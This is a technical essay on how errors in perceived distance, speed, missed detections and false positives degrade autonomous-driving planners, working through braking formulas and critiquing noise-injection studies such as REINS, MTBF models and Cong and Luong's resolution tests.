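
### What an error costs in metres

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at speed $v$ behind the van, which drives at speed $w$ and suddenly brakes to a stop. With a braking deceleration of $b$, the van still covers $w^2/(2b)$. The ego vehicle carries on at full speed for a reaction time $r$, then brakes equally hard, and covers $vr + v^2/(2b)$ in total. To stop short of the van, it needs a starting gap at least as large as the difference:

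$$g = vr + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{w^2}{2b}$$

If both vehicles drive at 15 m/s and the reaction time is 1 second, the braking terms cancel and the required gap is 15 m. Any distance beyond that is the planner's margin.

Overestimating the distance reduces this margin by the size of the error. If the true gap is 18 m and perception reports 20 m, the planner calculates a margin of 5 m, but the true margin is 3 m. The error doesn't change the required gap, so the margin shrinks by 2 m at any speed.

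A speed error changes the required gap instead. If perception reports the van's speed as $w+\Delta$, the planner underestimates the gap it needs by

$$\frac{(w+\Delta)^2-w^2}{2b} \approx \frac{w}{b}\,\Delta$$

When the van ahead is travelling at $w$ = 15 m/s and both vehicles can brake at $b$ = 6 m/s², an error of 1 m/s in the van's perceived speed shifts the required gap by about 2.5 m. The shift is a little under 1 m when the van is travelling at 5 m/s and about 5 m when it is travelling at 30 m/s. On a slippery road where both vehicles can brake only half as hard, these figures double.

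The formula also lets us compare a detector's published position and velocity errors in metres. The camera system by Käppeler and colleagues had a position error of 0.36 m and a velocity error of 0.168 m/s. Behind a van at 15 m/s, that velocity error changes the required gap by about 0.4 m, which is roughly the size of the position error. The lidar detector CenterPoint had errors of 0.461 m and 3.028 m/s on the truck data. If it overstated the van's speed by 3.028 m/s, the planner would underestimate the required gap by 8.3 m, eighteen times the position error. This is an upper estimate, because published velocity errors also include errors in speed across the road.

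Many planners and safety rules use time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A 30 m gap that closes at 5 m/s leaves 6 seconds. Overestimating the gap by 3 m raises the estimate to 6.6 seconds, and underestimating the closing speed by 1 m/s raises it to 7.5 seconds. The speed error has the larger effect here because 1 m/s is a fifth of the closing speed, while 3 m is a tenth of the gap. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, the distance error has the larger effect, raising the estimate from 2 seconds to 2.2, while the speed error raises it to 2.14.

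If a planner uses a fixed threshold, even a small error in perceived distance can decide whether the car brakes. One rule that Cui and colleagues list for their planner, REINS, prescribes moderate braking when the time to collision is below 3.5 seconds and the gap is below 40 m. The rule applies when the ego vehicle approaches a car 34 m ahead at 10 m/s. If perception reports the gap as 36 m, the time to collision rises from 3.4 to 3.6 seconds, and the rule no longer applies.

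### How large is a critical error?

In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) built a monitor that checks a car's perception against lidar data and physically plausible motion. They decided that it must catch position errors of about 1 m and speed errors of about 3 m/s. A position error of 1 m can put a car in the wrong lane, or a pedestrian on the road instead of the pavement. They consider 3 m/s the typical speed difference between a pedestrian who stands still and one who moves. They add that no universal threshold exists, because the same error can be safe in one situation and unsafe in another.

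The critical values of 1 m and 3 m/s are both debatable. Buerkle and colleagues describe 1 m as half the width of a lane, but half of a 3 m lane is 1.5 m. However, a car 2 m wide in the middle of that lane has only 0.5 m to spare on each side, so an error just over 0.5 m already makes it appear to intrude on the next lane. The speed value looks too high for pedestrians. People walk at about 1.4 m/s, so an error of less than half the critical value could make a walking pedestrian appear to be standing still, and she would cover more than 4 m in the next three seconds. The speed value is also high for fast traffic, since overstating the speed of a van at 15 m/s by 3 m/s makes the calculated required gap more than 8 m too short. Both values make sense for a monitor, which would raise constant false alarms if it reacted to ordinary sensor noise, but smaller errors can still be dangerous.

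Buerkle and colleagues also argue that reporting an actor as too close is typically not safety-critical, because the car then drives more cautiously. The following-gap formula supports this for a vehicle ahead. With crossing traffic, neither direction of error is always safe. If perception overstates a cyclist's speed, she seems to reach the car's path sooner and leave it sooner, so the planner may expect the lane to be free while she is still in it.

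### Noise on all inputs at once

The REINS study measured how collisions increase when every input is noisy. Five times a second, the REINS planner chooses whether to change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. It looks up driving rules written by a language model and forecasts the result of each manoeuvre with a learned traffic model. Cui and colleagues compared it with Plan-R1, a reinforcement-learning planner and the strongest of their eight baselines.

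Each test episode simulated 20 seconds of highway driving, with 15 visible vehicles that braked and changed lanes in response to the ego vehicle. Cui and colleagues added zero-mean Gaussian noise to the observed variables, at 2.5%, 5% or 10% of each variable's standard deviation. In a separate condition, they dropped 5% of the frames.

| Input to the planner | Collision rate of REINS | Collision rate of Plan-R1 |
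|---|---|---|
| No noise | 5.67% | 12.83% |
| 2.5% noise | 5.92% | 13.71% |
| 5% noise | 6.51% | 15.42% |
| 10% noise | 8.14% | 19.87% |
| 5% of frames dropped | 6.88% | 16.50% |

At the highest noise level, the collision rate rose by 2.5 percentage points for REINS and by 7.0 for Plan-R1. The relative rises were much closer, at 44% and 55%. Most of the absolute difference arises because Plan-R1 collided more than twice as often on clean input. With the same relative rise as REINS, its rate would still have increased by 5.6 points. Cui and colleagues are right that REINS degrades more slowly at every noise level, but its advantage in sensitivity to noise is smaller than it appears from the absolute figures.

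They attribute the advantage to two features of REINS. Its thresholds include a margin derived from data, and it checks each action with a forecast over several steps rather than a single reading. The noise test did not remove these features one at a time, so it cannot confirm the explanation. A separate test on clean input does show how important the forecasts are. When the team replaced the learned traffic model with the assumption that everything moves at constant velocity, the collision rate rose to 8.47%, slightly higher than with 10% noise.

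A case study on recorded German highway traffic suggests why Plan-R1 might have less room for error. When another car cut in, REINS began to slow down after 0.5 seconds, while Plan-R1 braked hard after 1 second. A planner that reacts later even with accurate input has less time left to absorb an error. However, this is only one scene, and the team chose it to illustrate the strengths of its own planner, REINS.

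For both planners, dropping 5% of the frames did more harm than 5% noise but less than 10% noise. An episode has 100 frames, so about five go missing. If they go missing at random, most gaps last only 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 5 m. A dropped frame affects the whole scene, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when perception misses a single road user.

The table cannot show whether distance or speed errors caused the extra collisions, because the noise affected both at once, along with time to collision, the ego vehicle's own speed and road friction. The noise is also hard to picture because it was scaled to each variable's standard deviation. If the gaps had a standard deviation of 20 m, 10% noise would mean a typical error of 2 m, whether the other car was 10 m or 100 m away. The noise in time to collision is even harder to picture, because time to collision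 grows without limit as the closing speed approaches zero. Unless the simulator caps it, 10% of its standard deviation could exceed the 2 seconds at which one of the rules calls for emergency braking.

### Errors in distance alone

*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* comes closer to testing distance error alone. Its policies drive in a simulator that replays recorded Waymo scenes with reactive traffic. They receive 120 lidar-like distances to obstacles within 50 m, but not the speeds of other road users. The study scales these distances to between 0 and 1, so a noise level of 0.01 corresponds to 0.5 m and 0.1 to 5 m.

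*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* penalizes safety violations at each time step, with 2 points for a crash and 2 for leaving the road. It tests a policy trained with Constrained Policy Optimization, a reinforcement-learning method that limits such penalties during training. Even relatively low noise raised this policy's penalty from about 2 points per scenario to over 10, or from about one violation to more than five, counting each time step separately. A version trained with an extra network that predicts how soon the next violation will occur stayed below 3 points at every noise level.

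The cost combines crashes with leaving the road, and the original policy already left the road in 16% of scenarios on clean input, so some of the added cost could come from poor steering instead of collisions. The more robust version, which the study describes as conservative, reached its destination in 82% of scenarios on clean input, compared with 88% for the original. Its actions changed less under noise, but its more cautious driving may also have left it more room for error.

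An older experiment used errors that grow with distance. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) trained a policy to drive on a three-lane motorway in SUMO, a traffic simulator. They then misreported other vehicles' positions by ±5% or ±10% of their distance. They ran 100 one-minute scenarios for each error size, with both perfect and imperfect human drivers around it.

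The car had no collisions with either 5% or 10% errors. With perfect drivers around it, its average speed was 19.87 m/s on clean input, 19.88 m/s with 5% errors and 19.65 m/s with 10% errors. With imperfect drivers, 10% errors also reduced its average speed by 0.22 m/s, or about 1%.

However, hand-written safety rules were active throughout the noise test. If the car came too close to the vehicle in front, the rules made it brake as hard as possible until it matched that vehicle's speed. They also blocked lane changes in front of faster vehicles. Without these rules, the policy had collided in 2% to 4% of scenarios even when no noise was added. Makantasis and colleagues therefore tested the policy and the rules together, not how the policy alone copes with wrong distances. Zero collisions in only 100 runs is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

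*SpaceDrive* (2025) tested a planner based on a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text. The test shifted all depth estimates by 5% or added 5% random noise, which misplaces a van 25 m away by about 1.25 m. The average distance between the planned and recorded trajectories stayed at 1.80 m. *SpaceDrive* attributes this to the model's understanding of the scene, which can make up for inaccurate depth. The test was open loop, though, so a slightly worse plan could not bring the car closer to the van in the next frame.

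None of these experiments varied only the speed of other road users and counted the resulting collisions. Li and Yang varied location and velocity separately, but no car carried out the altered plans. Other recent noise tests disturb different inputs. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* found a gradual decline when it corrupted the depth of traffic lights and signs. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) added GPS errors of 0.2 to 4 m to the ego vehicle's position.

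These studies therefore cannot confirm that, at 15 m/s, a speed error of 1 m/s does as much harm to a learned planner's driving as a distance error of 2.5 m. This would be fairly simple to test with a planner that receives positions and velocities as data, such as PlanT 2.0 in CARLA. A tester would run one sweep of distance errors alone and another of speed errors alone, then compare the error sizes that lead to the same collision rate.

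### Does driving get worse gradually or suddenly?

In a simple braking scenario, the car stops in time if the distance error is smaller than its stopping margin and collides if the error is larger. Across many scenarios, the way the collision rate rises with error depends on how the margins are distributed. If a planner's margins are spread evenly between 0 and 10 m, each metre of lasting distance error adds 10 percentage points to the collision rate. If nearly all its margins lie between 2 and 3 m, an error of 1.5 m causes almost no collisions, but an error of 3 m causes a collision almost every time.

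Random noise smooths the curve, because even when noise is low, an occasional error uses up the margin. With a margin of 3 m and a standard deviation of 1 m, about 0.1% of errors use it up. Doubling the standard deviation raises that share to about 7%. Harm can therefore grow faster than the noise without any sudden jump.

In the REINS table, each doubling of the noise roughly tripled the increase in collisions. At 2.5%, 5% and 10% noise, the collision rate rose by 0.25, 0.84 and 2.47 percentage points for REINS, and by 0.88, 2.59 and 7.04 points for Plan-R1. The 0.25-point increase may be chance, because even with 5,000 episodes per condition, each REINS figure would have a standard error of about 0.33 points. The steady rise for both planners is more convincing. A test that stopped at 2.5% noise would have greatly underestimated the harm at 10%.

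Errors chosen to do damage can worsen driving much more. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) simulated a left turn across oncoming traffic. The policies controlled the car's acceleration based on its speed and heading, and on the distance, direction and speed of the six nearest vehicles. A second network learned to make the car crash by shifting each of these numbers within a fixed limit. The table gives the share of successful turns for four of the seven policies, with the average speed in brackets. The first three learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, while IGCARL, the team's own policy, trained against a network of this kind.

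| Policy | No errors | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.03 | Limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% (13.1 m/s) | 41.3% (13.2 m/s) | 3.5% (13.6 m/s) | 1.0% (13.7 m/s) |
| SAC | 100% (13.1 m/s) | 99.2% (13.1 m/s) | 35.4% (13.6 m/s) | 6.5% (13.4 m/s) |
| TD3 | 74.4% (13.0 m/s) | 57.0% (12.4 m/s) | 3.4% (8.2 m/s) | 5.3% (11.8 m/s) |
| IGCARL | 100% (12.6 m/s) | 96.0% (12.5 m/s) | 74.5% (12.7 m/s) | 87.2% (12.8 m/s) |

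PPO and SAC both had perfect success rates on clean input. At the smallest error limit, PPO lost more than half its successes, while SAC lost almost none. SAC's success rate then fell sharply between 0.01 and 0.03. The clean scores did not show that the two would differ, and testing only at 0.01 would have made SAC look robust.

IGCARL did better at a limit of 0.05 than at 0.03. This should be impossible in a true worst-case test, because the larger limit allows every error that the smaller one does. Either the adversary did not find the worst errors, or the two tests differed in some other way, such as how the team trained the policy. The success rates are therefore best read as results against one particular adversary.

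Fan and colleagues also tested random errors, but measured only how much the chosen acceleration changed, not how often the car crashed. The changes were small, at most 0.15 for IGCARL. However, the random errors were smaller than the adversary's, even when both were labelled 0.05. The adversary could shift each input number by 0.05, whereas in the random test 0.05 was the combined length of all the errors, which is typically about 0.011 for each of the roughly 20 input numbers. Because the tests differ in both the size and the choice of errors, comparing them cannot show how much of the collapse is due to the adversary's choice.

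How much driving worsens may also depend on how long an error lasts. In the nuPlan tests of *Shift & Drift*, drifting errors in steering and acceleration lowered the closed-loop scores of two imitation-learned planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, by about 10 points more than fresh noise did. In one scene, Diffusion Planner moved away from the centre of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL, trained by reinforcement learning, stayed in the centre. These were errors in carrying out the plan, so they are only indirect evidence about perception, but they suggest that a lasting distance error could do much more harm than the fresh noise used in most of these tests.

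### Do planners brake too late or drive too cautiously?

How much a wrong distance or speed worsens driving depends partly on whether the error lasts. Suppose a car brakes when the reported gap is below 25 m, and the true gap shrinks by 1 m per frame. If the reported gap is always 2 m too long, the car always brakes 2 m too late. If the error is instead independent noise in each frame, with a standard deviation of 2 m, each frame brings another chance of a reading that is too short. In about 47% of approaches, at least one reading falls below 25 m while the true gap is still 26 m or more. In only about 8%, no reading has fallen below 25 m by the time the true gap is 24 m. If the car keeps braking once it has started, independent noise therefore makes it brake early more often than late. If it decides again in every frame, it may brake and release repeatedly.

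The motorway policy by Makantasis and colleagues became slightly more cautious under larger errors and drove more slowly. Fan and colleagues found that an adversary's errors made one planner drive faster and another slower. PPO drove at 13.7 m/s, compared with 13.1 m/s on clean input, and crashed in 99% of episodes. TD3 slowed to 8.2 m/s when the errors were limited to 0.03. It completed the turn in 3.4% of episodes and crashed in 45%, so in about half it did neither and presumably ran out of time. The adversary was designed to cause crashes, so PPO's higher speed does not show that ordinary perception errors would also make it drive faster.

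The effect of these errors also depends on the planner's design. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compared planners that compute a trajectory by optimisation instead of learning it from driving data. The test added noise to the positions and speeds of human-driven vehicles, with standard deviations of up to 0.2 m and 0.1 m/s. Two planners collided, in 27.27% and 18.18% of runs. Two others, which plan for uncertainty or for the worst case, slowed down unnecessarily and kept larger distances than needed.

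Noise this small probably did not cause most of those collisions. Behind a vehicle at 15 m/s, a distance error of 0.2 m and a speed error of 0.1 m/s together reduce the margin by less than half a metre. The planners' different assumptions about what the human drivers would do next are a more likely cause. The sample may also have been tiny, since the percentages match three and two collisions in 11 runs.

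A collision rate alone can't always distinguish late braking from excessive caution. A planner that stops for every doubtful reading may have no collisions and still be useless in traffic, and if it brakes suddenly, the car behind may hit it. The REINS noise table contains only collision rates, so it doesn't show whether the planners braked later, more often or both. To find out, a tester would also record the ego vehicle's average speed, the share of routes it completed and the true gap at which it began to brake.

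## What happens when a road user is missed?

If perception places the van at 27 m instead of 25 m, the planner still brakes for it, only a little late, but if perception misses the van, the planner does not brake for it at all. In the Intelligent Driver Model, for example, overestimating the gap only weakens the braking term, whereas missing the van removes that term, and the car accelerates towards its target speed as if the lane were empty.

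A planner can also respond cautiously to a doubtful measurement by leaving more room around a box with low confidence or a wide error range. But a missing actor has no box or confidence value, so the input looks the same as it would for an empty road. The harm depends on which actor is missing, when, and for how long.

### Which missed obstacle does the most harm?

Li and Yang tested whether the nearest missed obstacle is the most dangerous, using a car that drives at 14 m/s towards a stationary vehicle that perception has missed. They compared two settings of their planner. The comfort setting never brakes harder than 4 m/s² and needs about 30 m to stop, while the safety setting can brake at 6 m/s² and needs about 20 m.

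By the TIP score, failing to detect an obstacle is worst at 30 m for the softer-braking car. At that distance, the car just manages to stop if it detects the obstacle and crashes if it doesn't. At 20 or 25 m, it would crash even if it detected the obstacle, so a miss makes less difference. By the same reasoning, the worst distance for the harder-braking car should be about 20 m. By PKL, however, missing a closer obstacle was worse for both cars.

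A miss at 20 m still does harm, because braking would have lowered the impact speed. At 4 m/s², the braking itself takes 24.5 m, so about 5.5 m of the 30 m stopping distance must pass before the brakes take full effect. On that assumption, detecting the obstacle lowers the impact speed from 14 m/s to 8.9 m/s if it is 20 m away and to 6.3 m/s if it is 25 m away. At 30 m, the car stops in time. A miss therefore does the most harm at 30 m, but the harm rises gradually towards that distance.

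Beyond 30 m, the car can still stop if the miss ends early enough. For an obstacle at distance $D$, a speed $v$ and a stopping distance $D_s$, the longest miss that the car can afford is

$$t = \frac{D-D_s}{v}$$

If an obstacle is 40 m away, the softer-braking car has 10 m to spare, which it covers in 0.7 seconds. A detector that runs ten times a second could therefore miss the obstacle in seven consecutive frames without causing a crash.

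### How long does the miss last?

Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in 10% of its frames. If each miss is independent of the one before, the probability that it misses her in five given frames in a row is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

But the usual causes of a miss, such as a parked car in front of her or low sun, last longer than a tenth of a second. If each miss continues into the next frame with a probability of 0.9, the probability becomes

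$$0.1 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.066$$

This is more than 6,500 times as high, and at 14 m/s the car covers 7 m in those five frames.

Both detectors have the same miss rate, but the second has far fewer gaps, and they last longer. On average, it detects the pedestrian for nine seconds and then loses her for one. Over a ten-second approach, the chance of at least one gap of half a second or more is below 0.1% with independent misses and about 53% with persistent ones. The value of 0.9 is only an illustration, and a tester would have to estimate it from a real detector's output.

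This model is a two-state Markov chain in which an actor is either detected or missed, and the chance of switching depends only on the current state. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* used such a chain to hide the vehicle in front of a simulated car. The car approached this lead vehicle, which averaged 7, 10 or 15 m/s, on a straight road and followed it to a red traffic light. The study varied the long-run detection rate from 0 to 100% and the average time between switches up to 10 seconds, with at least 30 runs per experiment. The planner, from the open-source driving system Apollo 3.5, was not learned.

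The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more than the detection rate. Even when perception rarely detected the vehicle in front, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. The study plots the two quantities separately, but a low detection rate also makes long gaps more likely, so the plots can't fully separate their effects.

Long gaps are much worse than short ones because the distance the car gains on the van grows with the square of the gap's length. Suppose the car follows the van at the same speed and accelerates at 1.5 m/s² whenever the van disappears from its input. After $t$ seconds it has gained $\frac{1}{2}\times 1.5 \times t^2$ metres, which is 0.19 m after half a second and almost 19 m after five seconds. Ten half-second gaps hide the van for as long as one five-second gap, but the car gains only about 2 m in total if it returns to the van's speed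 after each one. In both cases, it gains more distance while slowing down again.

Even short gaps can be harmful. In the REINS test, collisions increased even though most dropped frames left gaps of only 0.2 seconds. However, the whole scene was missing during those gaps.

Brief interruptions in tracking can also deprive the planner of information about motion. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* includes a scenario in which a pedestrian crosses the road in front of the car. The perception system detected her in every frame but sometimes lost track of her and treated her as a new obstacle. As the probability of losing track approached 0.5, the system could no longer estimate her velocity, so the planner failed to predict her path and did not brake. The study compares this with a fatal crash in March 2018, in which an experimental automated car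 hit a pedestrian.

Frequent interruptions were therefore easy to tolerate when following a vehicle but dangerous with the pedestrian. The vehicle in front is already in the car's path, so its position alone is enough reason to brake. The planner needs the pedestrian's velocity to predict that she is about to enter the path. A short miss could have the same effect as frequent interruptions if the tracker gives her a new identity number when she reappears. A late first detection similarly leaves a trajectory predictor with too little of her past motion.

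### How often do misses change the plan?

In these examples, the missing actor was in the car's path or about to enter it. In ordinary traffic, a detector misses many actors that don't affect the plan. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Cong and Luong, 2026) examined how much a better detector helps a planner by running the same camera detector at image resolutions of 320 and 640 pixels and comparing the resulting plans.

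One of their tests used 1,440 recorded moments from nuPlan, with about 18.5 labelled actors in the front camera's view at each moment. The detector found 5.4 of these actors and added 0.83 false positives at the lower resolution, compared with 7.7 and 1.68 at the higher resolution. Detected actors kept their recorded positions and speeds, so the input contained misses and false positives but no distance or speed errors for real actors. Actors outside the camera's view stayed in the input.

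For the rule-based planner PDM-Closed, the choice of resolution affected between 24 and 104 of the 1,440 moments, depending on how Cong and Luong scored the plan. They count a moment as affected if the planner's loss, a score in which higher is worse, differs between the two resolutions, and as harmed if the higher resolution gives the higher loss. Neither definition compares the plan with one based on ground-truth input, so the small number of affected moments is not evidence that PDM-Closed copes well with missing most of the actors in view.

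Even the higher resolution missed about 11 of the 18.5 actors. If both resolutions miss a cyclist and the planned path runs into her, both get the same loss and the moment counts as unaffected. The low numbers therefore show only that finding about two more actors, with nearly one more false positive, rarely changed the score.

The numbers in the table depend strongly on the planner and the loss. The last two rows come from another test on nuScenes, in which detections that matched a real object were given that object's true position.

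| Planner | What the loss measures | Affected | Harmed, as a share of affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | collisions | 24 of 1,440 (1.7%) | 25.0% |
| PDM-Closed | collisions and clearance below 1 m | 45 of 1,440 (3.1%) | 44.4% |
| PDM-Closed | the same, plus deviation from the human path | 104 of 1,440 (7.2%) | 37.5% |
| IDM | collisions and clearance below 1 m | 5 of 1,440 (0.3%) | 40.0% |
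| Simple braking controller | too little or too much braking | 141 of 3,376 (4.2%) | 35.5% |
| Learned planner (the one behind PKL) | deviation from the human path | 1,179 of 2,655 (44.4%) | 50.9% |

False positives caused most of the changes in PDM-Closed's safety. When Cong and Luong removed them from both inputs, so that the two resolutions differed only in their misses, the number of affected moments fell from 45 to 6. The misses probably had little effect because the actors that only one resolution found were too far away to matter within the four seconds that the test scored. Within 10 m, both resolutions found 65% of actors. The false positives also had an unusually strong effect because Cong and Luong gave each of them a speed of zero, so one in the car's lane looked like a stopped vehicle.

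The learned planner responded to the change in resolution far more often than the other planners did. Its network processes the whole scene at once, and any added or missing box can shift its trajectory slightly. These shifts were about as likely to move the plan away from the human driver's path as towards it. Using the higher resolution in every frame reduced the average deviation from that path by only 1.3%. The planner had also trained on most of these scenes, and deviation from the human path does not measure safety. The result is stronger evidence of the planner's sensitivity to its input than of danger caused by the missing road users.

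All these scores rate a single plan before the car has driven any of it. To check whether they predict closed-loop results, Cong and Luong also let PDM-Closed drive on for eight seconds from selected moments. In the 70 cases where the resolution changed how safely it drove, the change agreed in direction with the single-plan score 57% of the time. The confidence interval is about 40% to 73%, so the agreement could be due to chance.

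*Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* tested misses directly, but of traffic lights and signs rather than road users. On the NAVSIM-v2 benchmark, LTF, a learned planner that uses camera images, scored 25.1 out of 100 on its own and 28.9 with added information about lights and signs. The score fell gradually when the study misplaced lights and signs, deleted some or added false ones, but it stayed above 25.1.

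The study takes this as a sign of robustness to moderate errors. However, the extra information had added only 3.8 points, so there was little benefit to lose. LTF also still received the camera images, so a traffic light that the tester had deleted could influence the plan through them. A planner that receives only a list of actors has no other source of information about a pedestrian missing from that list.

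### Why can more detections make a plan worse?

In every row of the table, the higher resolution made at least a quarter of the affected plans worse. The reason is clearest for the braking controller because its rule is simple. It calculates how hard the car must brake to stop 2 m short of the most urgent object in a corridor 2.4 m wide and up to 80 m long, then either keeps the car's speed or brakes at 2.5 or 6 m/s².

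In one nuScenes scene, the detector finds a bus at the higher resolution that it misses at the lower one. The bus is outside the corridor, but the position estimated from the image places it inside, so the car brakes hard unnecessarily. At the lower resolution, missing the bus happened to prevent this distance error from causing harm. In another scene, a bus detected only at the higher resolution is in the corridor, and the car brakes as it should.

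Cong and Luong gave every detection that matched a real object its true position, to rule out wrong positions as the only cause. Of the 141 affected frames, 50 still got worse at the higher resolution. In 76% of these 50 frames, the higher resolution added a false positive that the controller reacted to, and in only 6% did it recover an actor that the controller needed. Among the 91 frames that improved, it added such a false positive in 29% and recovered a needed actor in 62%. The detector used the same confidence threshold at both resolutions, and it reported more real actors and more false ones at the higher resolution.

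Whether an extra detection helps also depends on the planner. The change in resolution affected both the braking controller and the learned planner on 79 frames. On 40 of those, it improved the result for one and worsened it for the other. A tester therefore can't label a miss harmful or harmless without specifying the planner.

The braking test on all 850 labelled nuScenes scenes gave similar results, this time with positions estimated from the images. The higher resolution worsened 47% of the affected frames. Using it everywhere reduced the total loss by 1.1%, with a confidence interval from an 18% increase to a 17% reduction. Using it only where it helped, in at most a fifth of the frames, would have reduced the loss by 31%. No real car could choose frames this way, because it would need to know the results at both resolutions and the true scene in advance. The comparison does show that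 finding more actors had substantial benefits, and that the accompanying errors cancelled out most of them.

### How often would misses lead to a collision?

A miss causes a collision only if it happens in a dangerous situation. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, use this to convert a detector's miss rate into a mean time between failures (MTBF), where a failure is a collision. If misses and dangerous situations are independent, the collision rate $\lambda$ is

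$$\lambda = \lambda_p \times p_S$$

where $\lambda_p$ is the rate of misses that could cause a serious or fatal collision and $p_S$ is the share of driving time spent in dangerous situations.

The estimate of $p_S$ comes from 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. A situation counted as dangerous if the vehicle in front was braking, or the car behind was closing in and could reach it within five seconds. Situations were dangerous 30.8% of the time at 80 to 100 km/h, 17.6% at 100 to 130 km/h and 11.5% at 130 to 180 km/h. The average, weighted by how often vehicles drive at these speeds, is 19.9%, so in this model about one in five serious misses leads to a collision.

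Human drivers on German motorways have about one severe accident per 130,000 hours. To match them, a car could have only one serious miss in about 26,000 hours of driving (130,000 × 0.199). A published lidar detector had three serious misses, totalling 17 frames, in 1.4 hours of recordings. That is 12.1 missed frames per hour, which corresponds to a severe collision every 25 minutes under the model.

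Oboril and colleagues present this figure as a demonstration of the method and expect a real car, with several types of sensor, to do much better. They assumed the worst case, in which the vehicle in front is stationary and the car is travelling at the speed limit. The detector data also didn't come from motorways, and three misses are too few to estimate the miss rate reliably.

The estimate depends heavily on how one counts misses. The model treats every missed frame as a separate event. Counting the three continuous misses instead lowers the miss rate to 2.1 per hour and raises the estimated time between collisions from 25 minutes to 2.3 hours. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores duration and treats one miss of 500 frames like 100 misses of five frames. At five frames per second, the three misses in their data lasted 1.1 seconds on average, long enough for a car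 at 14 m/s to travel about 16 m.

The model also assumes that every serious miss in a dangerous situation causes a collision, which makes the estimate too pessimistic because a car can often recover from a brief miss. But it treats misses and danger as independent, which may make the estimate too optimistic, because dense traffic both hides vehicles behind one another and shortens the gaps between them.

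### How many false positives is it worth accepting?

A detector assigns a confidence score to each possible object and reports only those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives, so the best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Oboril and colleagues consider false positives much less dangerous on motorways. They calculate that a false positive can cause a severe rear-end collision only if it keeps the car in an emergency stop for more than a second. At 130 km/h, a one-second false positive has that effect only if the following vehicle is less than 20 m away. They therefore leave false positives out of their motorway estimate. They also leave out distance and speed errors, which they consider negligible compared with misses. This second omission is harder to accept, because a large speed error can make the calculated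 safe gap several metres too short.

The loss that Cong and Luong use for their braking controller puts a price on both errors. If $a$ is the chosen deceleration, $a^*$ the deceleration needed and $a_{\text{prev}}$ the previous command, then for all but the largest shortfalls it is

$$L = (a^*-a)_+^2 + 0.12\,(a-a^*)_+^2 + 0.02\,|a-a_{\text{prev}}|$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. A shortfall of 8 m/s² or more adds a further penalty of 6. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² without need, as it did for the bus outside its corridor, the loss is 0.12 × 36 + 0.02 × 6 = 4.44. If it keeps its speed when it should have braked at 6 m/s², the loss is 36.

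Suppose the car has to choose between these two actions for an object that is real with probability $p$. Braking is better when $36p$ is larger than about $4.44(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above about 11%. By this standard, the car should brake hard for many objects that probably do not exist. The threshold depends on the chosen weights, though, and a truck close behind would justify a higher one.

When Cong and Luong raised the threshold at the higher resolution so that both resolutions produced the same number of boxes, the number of moments with worse safety for PDM-Closed fell from 20 to 9, while the number with better safety stayed about the same (25 and 26). These few cases are only weak evidence that better thresholds solve the problem. In the braking test with true positions, the same adjustment slightly raised the harmed share, from 35.5% to 38.5%.

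Another way to suppress false positives is to wait until a detection has persisted. On KITTI, Cong and Luong kept a detection only if the detector had also found the object in the two previous frames. This removed 26% to 32% of the detections and delayed new ones by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 14 m/s covers 2.8 m. The share of harmed frames changed by at most 6.8 percentage points. Many of the harmful false positives evidently lasted for several frames, so filtering them out would require a longer delay.

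A noise-injection test should therefore vary miss rates and false-positive rates together. Deleting 20% of the actors without adding false positives simulates a detector with a high threshold, while adding many false positives without deleting any actors simulates one with a very low threshold. Running the planner on a real detector's output at several thresholds would show which combination of the two errors the planner handles best.

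## Does an unchanged score mean the planner is robust?

Suppose a tester reports every road user to the planner as 1 m farther away than it is, and the driving score stays at 85 out of 100. This does not show that the planner copes with distance errors of 1 m, because the score would also stay the same if the planner ignored other road users or if the test roads were empty.

### Four explanations for a flat curve

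If a planner's score stays the same as perception errors grow, there are at least four possible explanations, provided the test has enough scenarios to detect a change. The planner may tolerate the errors, it may ignore other road users, the scenarios may never have required it to react to them, or the score may not capture changes in its driving. Several of these can apply at once, and each needs its own control.

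A tester can check whether the planner ignores the actors by deleting all of them from its input while the simulator keeps them on the road. If the car drives exactly as before, the planner wasn't using them, and an unchanged score under small distance errors is not evidence of robustness. Comparing the plans as well as the scores, for example with PKL, also helps because a plan can change without affecting the score.

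To check for real tolerance, the tester corrupts only the perception of the actor that matters and increases the error until the car hits it. Even a tolerant planner has a limit, so its collision rate should eventually rise. If the ego vehicle follows the van with a margin of 3 m, a planner that uses the distance should fail at some error beyond 3 m. If it still stops in time when the van is reported 50 m too far away, it must be braking for some other reason. The test targets one actor because most missed detections in ordinary traffic don't affect the plan, and including them would obscure the effect of those that do.

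*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) applies this idea to planners that take in camera images and explain their decisions in words. It edits the images to remove only the object that the explanation gives as the reason, reruns the model, and compares the resulting shift in trajectory with the shift caused by blank images. The comparison is needed to judge the size of the shift, since 0.5 m is large if blank images move that model's trajectory by 0.6 m but small if they move it by 6 m.

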